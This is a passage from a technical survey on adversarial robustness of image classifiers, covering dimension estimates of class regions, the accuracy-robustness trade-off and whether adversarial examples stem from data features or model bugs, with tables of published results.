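| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

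These pictures are the most persuasive part of the evidence, because nothing in the starting noise looks like a horse. But the match with human perception is limited even in the most robust networks. The main directions of variation in their samples overlap with those in photographs only slightly more than random directions would.

### What the dimension estimates measure

Strictly speaking, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for each of these networks. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an image with a probability above 90% can move slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. The set of images people call cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, since a cat photograph with faint noise still shows a cat. The networks differ in how widely the samples spread in each direction.

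Shrinking a region to a tenth of its width in every direction divides its volume by 10³⁰⁷² but leaves its participation ratio unchanged. A high participation ratio therefore does not establish that a network accepts exponentially many more images than people do.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate has a different weakness in that it depends on scale. Facco and colleagues tested it on points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points it correctly gave a dimension of 2, but with more points the neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Adding faint noise to cat photographs could likewise raise their estimated dimension without changing what people see in them.

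A more serious problem is that the spread may come from the starting noise. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a small change is enough to make a standard network classify it confidently. The finished samples are therefore almost identical to the starting ones and must have almost the same spread.

The published numbers fit this explanation closely. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives how a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio. When every coordinate is known, N samples from a distribution with true ratio γ give a measured ratio of about 1/(1/N + 1/γ). A million images of pure noise would therefore give 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. The reported values are about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, over 130,000 for the ResNet-50 and over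 135,000 for CLIP.

The same check works for the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. From any one CIFAR-sized noise image, the squared distances to the others average 512, with a standard deviation of about 10. Among a million such images, the closest is at a squared distance of about 465 and the next closest at about 467, which gives an estimated dimension of about 465. The reported lower bound for the standard network is 500. For full-size images, the same calculation gives about 3,470, compared with 3,450 for CLIP. Since noise alone gives similar values, the meaningless prompt would be expected to give the same result as a real one, as it did.

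Salvatore and colleagues report similar evidence in their appendix. For standard networks, the samples' eigenvalues cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. The samples also contain fine and coarse patterns in equal strength, as white noise does.

The measured dimension may therefore just reflect the distance travelled. Suppose that, for every network, climbing adds variation to the noise only in the same 100 directions. The samples' participation ratio is 3,071 if the added part has an average squared length of 1, but 318 if that average is 300, because the 100 directions then dominate the variance. A network that needs longer perturbations would get a much lower dimension for this reason alone.

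### Other starting points and other measures

Changing the starting images would separate the network's contribution from that of the noise. For example, plain single-colour pictures vary in only three dimensions, so if climbs from them again needed only small changes to reach the class, the measured dimension could stay low. Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs in one test, for the "truck" class. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks. That supports using noise to compare distances, but they did not remeasure the dimension with those samples.

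They checked the effect of sample size. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate kept rising, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. Adding samples doesn't test the effect of the starting noise, because the new samples start from the same distribution and inherit its spread.

An earlier method does not depend on how widely such samples spread. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, took a training image from another class and searched only within a random flat slice through it. If the region for a class has codimension k, a slice generally needs about k dimensions to meet it. They increased the slice's dimension until the search reliably reached a probability of 50% for the class, then subtracted that number from 3,072 to estimate the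 region's dimension. Standard CIFAR-10 networks again had regions with more than 3,000 dimensions, so the high values do not come only from starting in noise. But this method measures how easily random slices reach a region, which again depends on how close the region is.

By this measure, better networks had higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose with the number of training images and the width of the network, and it was higher in networks that were more robust to random noise and other corruptions. Randomly shuffling the training labels lowered it. The one exception was averaging several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These experiments tested random corruptions rather than adversarial attacks, so they do not contradict the 18-network comparison, but they show that a lower dimension is not a general sign of a better network.

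For photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues (2022) report a participation ratio of about 260, while the later paper reports about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs on this measure. But the 2022 paper also reports that about 98 directions contain 90% of a class's variance, which would limit the participation ratio to about 121, so the later value is more credible.

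### Does lowering the dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that reducing the dimension of these regions is probably necessary for robustness. The correlation across 18 networks is consistent with that, but a common cause could also produce it. If a network's confidence changes slowly as the pixels change, small perturbations of photographs fail to change the assigned class, and noise images must be changed more before the network confidently assigns them to a class. Robust accuracy and the distance from the starting noise then both rise, and the measured dimension falls because the larger changes replace more of the noise.

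The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. The robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more. Many real cat photographs are therefore outside a robust network's region for "cat". The sampling also differed, because the climbs for the more robust networks sometimes needed momentum or added noise to succeed.

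Rescaling a network's scores can change the region without changing the network's robustness. Doubling every score leaves the highest score highest, so every label and the robust accuracy stay the same. But the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. With two classes, an image that had a probability of 75% now has 90%, and the region for each class grows to include all such images. To test whether the region's dimension affects robustness, an experiment would have to train otherwise identical networks to have regions of different dimension, measured from several kinds of starting image, and then compare their robust accuracy.

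## Must a classifier give up accuracy to become robust?

When training images are plentiful, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and training against larger perturbations lowers it more. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 against each of three perturbation sizes, then attacked each network with perturbations of the size used in its training.

| L∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
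|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

With standard training, the same architecture reached 92.20% on clean images and less than 1% under any of these attacks.

The best possible robust classifier may make more mistakes on clean images than the best ordinary one, in which case neither more data nor better methods would remove the loss in accuracy. Or a classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, and current networks may fall short of it because they have too few training images, an unsuitable training method or the wrong architecture.

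### A dataset on which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that there can be a permanent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their artificial dataset, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

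Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. A classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can barely change the strong feature, x₁, because 0.06 is small compared with 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right with probability p with or without an attack.

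To be more accurate than that, a classifier has to trust the weak features when they conflict with x₁. On clean data, a conflict occurs with probability 1 − p, when x₁ is wrong. Under attack, it occurs with probability p, when x₁ is right. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier must treat them alike. Let q be the probability that it sides with x₁ in a conflict. Its clean error rate is then at least (1 − p)q. If that error rate is at most δ, q is at most δ/(1 − p), and the robust accuracy, about pq, is at most

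pδ/(1 − p)

A classifier could also gain some robust accuracy by predicting the opposite label when x₁ and the weak features agree on one, but this lowers clean accuracy so much that the same bound holds.

For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ achieves it. More training data would not raise these limits, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

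Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. This agrees with Jetley and colleagues' claim that suppressing vulnerable directions reduces accuracy, although a linear classifier has far fewer ways to use its inputs than a deep network.

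### Does the attack change the true label?

An attacked input usually belongs to the other class according to the statistics of the artificial dataset. In the example with 10,000 weak features, if a typical attacked input with x₁ = +1 and weak features that point to −1 appeared in clean data, its label would be over three million times as likely to be −1 as +1. A classifier that predicts −1 is using the evidence correctly, and its prediction counts as a mistake only because the attacker started from an input labelled +1.

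Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an even plainer example of this. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has a 100% error rate under attack, because an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into the next stripe. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Robustness and accuracy conflict here because the perturbation is as wide as the stripes, so it can change an input's true label.

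In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object that such examples do not describe photographs. Researchers choose image perturbations that people cannot notice, so people already classify images without facing the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that nobody has shown people to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Networks outperform people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that people ignore.

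This reply narrows the disagreement to accuracy beyond the human level. If the last few points of accuracy depend on evidence that a small perturbation can reverse, a robust classifier has to give them up. The artificial dataset shows that this is possible, but experiments would have to establish whether photographs also have labels that only such evidence can reveal. Dependence on such evidence also seems unlikely to explain a loss of nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10, because people can easily classify most of its images.

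### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distances between images of different classes. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
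|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack size.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each point to the class with the closest possible input. A perturbation shorter than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. If the separation of 0.212 measured for CIFAR-10 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

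They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The theorem does not apply to the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes are not separated. The weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value in either class, and x₁ sometimes does not match the label.

But the distances in the table are between images in finite collections, while the theorem requires the distance between all possible images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. Also, the L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single colour value, so two unrelated photographs are almost certain to be far apart whatever they show. Yang and colleagues accept that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They argue, reasonably, that close pairs must be rare if none appear in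 the test sets. They also cite other researchers who calculated the unavoidable robust error on standard datasets and found none at the usual attack sizes.

The theorem also does not provide a way to learn the classifier. A new photograph of a cat may be as far from the nearest cat in the training set as from the nearest dog, so comparing it with the training images does not reveal its class. The ideal classifier works because it can compare the photograph with every possible cat.

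### How far the best robust boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) examines classes that overlap. It compares the most accurate classifier for such data, which assigns each point to the more probable class, with the classifier that, of all possible two-class classifiers, has the lowest error rate under perturbations of length up to ε.

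The boundary that is most accurate on clean inputs can differ from the one that is most accurate under attack. Suppose 80% of inputs come from a normal distribution centred at −1 and 20% from one centred at 1, both with standard deviation 1. The most accurate boundary on clean inputs is at 0.693. An attacker who can move each input by 0.1 in effect moves the centres to −0.9 and 0.9, so the best boundary under attack is at 0.693/0.9, or 0.770. Moving the boundary there lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points, because both labels are almost equally probable near the original boundary.

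Morris and colleagues proved that this behaviour is general under their assumptions. Every point in either classifier's region lies within a constant times ε of the other's region if the ideal boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Two of the three authors had earlier obtained a limit proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. That limit is very weak when d is large. For ε = 0.01 in 20 dimensions, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.81, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

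The proof takes the point where the robust region extends farthest beyond the ideal one and removes a ball from the robust region there. If the point were too far out, this would lower the error rate under attack, which is impossible because the robust region already has the lowest possible rate. The point must therefore lie close to the ideal boundary.

The theorem requires data spread through the whole input space, with probabilities that vary smoothly near the boundary. It also requires one class to overtake the other at a definite rate at the boundary. Photographs near a thin data manifold do not meet the first requirement, and neither does the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, whose strong feature takes only two values. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier result as being about linear classifiers, but it holds for all classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because their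 assumptions differ.

"Geometric accuracy" in the paper's title means the distance between regions rather than the error rate. The constants in the bounds depend on the data, and in the smooth case they typically grow in proportion to the dimension, so even a bound proportional to ε may allow a large shift for images with thousands of pixels.

For a classifier fitted to a finite sample, the proof requires between about ε^(−1.5d) and ε^(−3d) examples. With ε = 0.1 and only d = 20 dimensions, that is between 10³⁰ and 10⁶⁰. So the theorem is evidence that the ideal trade-off can be mild, but it does not show how to find a robust classifier with a realistic amount of data.

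### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang and colleagues split a classifier's error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. Both parts of the equation can be zero, so it does not imply a trade-off. The equation also suggests a way to train a network, with a separate loss term for each part.

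TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and for a perturbed one. An attack much like PGD finds the perturbation that maximizes this difference. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues designed it instead compares the output for the perturbed image with the true label. In TRADES, a single number sets the weight of the penalty and therefore how much clean accuracy the network loses. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031 and a 20-step attack.

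| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

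Mixing clean images into adversarial training has a similar effect. When half of each batch was unmodified, the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network for the 8/255 limit rose from 79.57% to 84.72% on clean images but fell from 41.93% to 37.56% under attack.

These curves show the accuracy one architecture can reach with one method and one training set. Changing the method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, to TRADES on the house-number dataset. With a penalty weight of 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

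The loss of accuracy from robust training also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift they tried rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. A photograph of a cat taken with a tilted camera is still a typical photograph of a cat, so training on tilted images also prepares a network for inputs it may receive in use.

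### Too few training images

Adversarially trained networks can be both accurate and robust on their training images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The architecture could therefore represent a classifier that was accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but its accuracy and robustness did not fully carry over to new ones.

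Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness can require far more data than accuracy. In their example, as Tsipras and colleagues summarise it, a simple linear classifier could still achieve perfect clean and robust accuracy if it had unlimited data.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose that each of 10,000 features averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier that takes its weights from a single labelled example is more than 99.9% accurate, because the useful parts of the weights add up over all the features while the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can exploit the noise in every weight and fool the classifier almost every time. If the classifier averages 25 examples instead, the noise in its weights shrinks to a fifth, and the same attack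 almost never works.

Schmidt and colleagues' result explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues found a possible cause in how a model's weights are set when the data don't fully determine them. They studied linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights.

Adding a correctly labelled training example can make a model less accurate. Suppose the correct weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. A model that chooses the smallest weights that fit its data sets both to 0. Now add an example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right by luck, is now wrong. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 10 in real data, the average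 squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Perturbed training images can do similar harm, and enough further data would undo it.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as they used more labelled images. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy with little data and hurt it with a lot. The two findings could describe different parts of one curve. Min and colleagues proved that when perturbations are too weak to change the correct answer, the accuracy loss can first grow with the amount of data and then shrink to zero. They also found that when perturbations are strong enough to change the correct answer, the accuracy loss remains even with unlimited data.

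Two more sources suggest that training data matters. Stutz and colleagues showed on letter images that extra training data can make up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mostly studies networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

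Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, which other groups had proposed, a network trained in the standard way labels a large collection of new images. A second network then undergoes adversarial training on the original and newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear models without noise in the labels, the method improves robustness without reducing accuracy. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

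| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures with the extra images. Standard training improved too, so adversarial training should be compared with standard training on the same images. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. More data therefore removed a good part of the trade-off in this experiment, but not all of it, and the trend alone is not enough to tell whether even more data would remove the rest.

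### Comparing architectures

Comparisons between networks with standard training are weaker evidence of a trade-off. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, to NASNet, with 82.7%. They measured the smallest perturbation that turned each image into a randomly chosen other class. They found that this distance fell in a straight line with the logarithm of the error rate:

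L∞ distance = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, so NASNet, the most accurate network, would be more than three times as easy to fool as AlexNet.

However, Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, those on the frontier, where no other network tested was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness must fall as accuracy rises along any such frontier, because a network that beat another on both measures would exclude it. Choosing these networks therefore guarantees a downward slope, and only the shape of the decline is informative. The line also reaches zero robustness at an accuracy of about 88%, so it cannot describe more accurate classifiers.

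Among the other networks, accuracy and robustness were only loosely related. One small MobileNet had an accuracy of 59.1%, slightly higher than AlexNet's, but was among the easiest networks to fool. Networks of the same family had similar robustness despite large differences in size, and within three families the deeper versions withstood slightly larger L∞ perturbations. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size. Their data are consistent with the loss of robustness having come from the designs people happened to choose in pursuit of accuracy.

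In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the input instead of the network's layers. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by inserting rows and columns of fixed-value pixels. In the main test, the images grew from 32 to 160 pixels on each side, so 24 of every 25 pixels contained no information. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which could also change the inserted pixels, fell from 0.07% to 0.00%.

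The ordinary network had almost no robustness to begin with, so the fall is too small to demonstrate a trade-off. Resetting the inserted pixels to their fixed value after the attack restored accuracy to 88.11% for PGD and 86.25% for AutoAttack, which shows that most of the harmful change was in those pixels. Because they never vary in training, standard training does not limit the network's response to them. The experiment therefore demonstrates the off-manifold mechanism in a setting where the extra directions are known exactly.

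Resetting the pixels is not a proven defence, because the attacks did not account for it. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels. A basic ten-step attack reduced accuracy to 60.02%, well below the figure for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally much stronger, so this result suggests that the attacks were not aimed at the repaired classifier.

Bai and colleagues take the results to mean that the network gains accuracy by making its loss steeper in the added directions, which would explain the trade-off geometrically. The experiment does not establish that the steepness causes the gain. Some of the gain could come from the larger images, which give a convolutional network more positions at which to compute features. A classifier that inserted the pixels itself, where no attacker could reach them, would keep the higher accuracy without exposing the added directions.

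### Where practice stands

Adversarially trained networks have become much more robust since 2017 without losing more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, while the top network in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.28% under AutoAttack.

The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed less, from 7.9 points in 2017 to 5.9 now (93.6% for the most robust network and 99.5% for the best undefended one). But the robust network made 2.6 times as many mistakes on clean images as the undefended one in 2017, and now makes about 13 times as many. The current figures compare the best networks of each kind, which may differ in size and training data, so robustness may not account for the whole difference.

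On ImageNet, methods that guarantee robustness still give up a lot of accuracy. *LipNeXt*, for example, classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Guaranteeing robustness is harder than resisting known attacks, so these methods lose more accuracy than robustness alone requires.

Larger networks and more data improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with diminishing returns. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the effects of network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificially generated images. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, and they used the formulas to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation was used. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks were still far less robust than human vision.

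Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90%, because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. So the objection to the artificial datasets, that the attack changes the right answer, also applies to a small part of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The distances Yang and colleagues measured do not rule this out, because a perturbed photograph can become ambiguous without coming close to any other photograph in the dataset.

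## Do adversarial examples come from the data or from the model?

A network may be fragile because its training images contain fragile patterns that predict the label, so any method that optimizes for accuracy will use them. The fragility may instead come from the architecture, the training method or the random starting weights, in which case another network could fit the same images without being fragile.

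Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case that adversarial examples come from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust.

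Training for accuracy alone can make a classifier rely heavily on such features. Suppose the two classes are normal distributions centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. A classifier that uses only the first direction is wrong 2.3% of the time, and a typical input is a distance of 1 from its boundary. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so the second direction gets over 60 times the weight of the first. This classifier is wrong on about one in 30 million inputs, but a typical input is only 0.12 from its boundary. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed classes, vulnerability comes from this kind of mismatch between how the data vary and how the attacker measures distance.

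### Learning from wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "frog", which would look like a mistake to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

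In one version, they chose the targets at random, so the visible content of a picture had almost no relation to its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as taking the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network that learned the visible content under this rule would call an ordinary dog a frog and get every test image wrong.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
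|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%. Under the fixed rule, the new network could have learned to recognise frogs only from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also distinguish frogs in unmodified photographs.

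A purely accidental weakness would not produce this result. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the second coordinate is zero for all real data, and an attack works almost entirely by changing it. A new classifier trained on the attacked points could learn to use the second coordinate, but that would not help it classify real data.

Some of the accuracy with random targets may come from visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argues that an attack can add faint robust cues of the target class, and calculates that these cues could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed rule guards against this better, because the visible content of the original class is much stronger than these cues and points to the wrong answer.

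Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the standard way. This trend fits the explanation, although five architectures is a small sample.

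### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that lack these useful patterns. Nakkiran's attack makes one CIFAR-10 network assign an image to the target class while ten other networks, trained from different random starts, keep assigning it to the original class. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

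Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples. The new network was right on only 2.5% of ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% when PGD had made the perturbations. On 75.9% of the test images, it gave the label that the rule assigned to the visible content, such as "frog" for a dog. The experiment shows that the perturbations carry no useful pattern for the target class, but they may contain non-robust features of the original class, because the attack also strengthens that class in the ten other networks. Those features would teach the new network the same wrong association as the visible content.

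Nakkiran's second example is harder to attribute to the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. After a single pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels made the network fragile because it forced the score to change steeply.

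Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between models, and that a model trained on the perturbed examples does not generalize to the original data, which supports their account of transfer.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are. For each successful attack on a network, they checked how much the perturbation changed the average output of four networks trained the same way from different random starts. They counted the attack as a "bug" if this change was small compared with the usual difference between images of the two classes. With the threshold set at a tenth of that difference, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255,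 the limit most researchers use, ordinary attacks on this network almost always affect patterns that other networks use too.

Bugs are also unstable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images, 85.7% of those with non-transferable perturbations returned to their original class, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's target class 95.1% of the time.

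Changing the training method can remove many bugs while leaving the shared features fragile. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network towards weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training therefore removes accidental weaknesses and also changes which features the network uses or how it responds to them.

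The measure is limited as evidence about the data because the four comparison networks had the same architecture and training method as the network under attack. A weakness caused by either could appear in all five networks and count as a feature of the data.

### Do the patterns help other learning methods?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. They trained networks on unlabelled images using three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's outputs.

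The training sets were made with another method from Ilyas and colleagues. It starts from an unrelated picture and adjusts the pixels until the features in a chosen network's last hidden layer match those of a training image. The picture then receives that image's label. The new images contain mostly non-robust features if the chosen network had standard training, and mostly robust ones if it had adversarial training.

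Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from each set by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, were as follows.

| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

For the worst of the four methods on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised learning rather than "real" features. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

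These results are compatible with the relabelling experiment. Non-robust features can predict the class and still be of little use to a method that learns without labels, because these faint patterns vary much less than the visible content of a picture. The comparison shows that the training objective strongly affects whether a network uses such features.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether robustness could come from the data. They gave an ordinary network standard training on images that contained mostly robust features, and it became noticeably robust without training on adversarial examples. They took this as evidence that vulnerability is a property of the dataset and is not tied to standard training.

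Later tests have weakened this claim. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network correctly classified 42.2% of images under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255, it scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Li and colleagues found about 12% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack. To see which features the new network had learned, Crawford and colleagues used it to generate another set of images. These resembled the images from ordinary networks, which suggests that non-robust features had returned even though the edited images encouraged robustness.

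### Fragile before training

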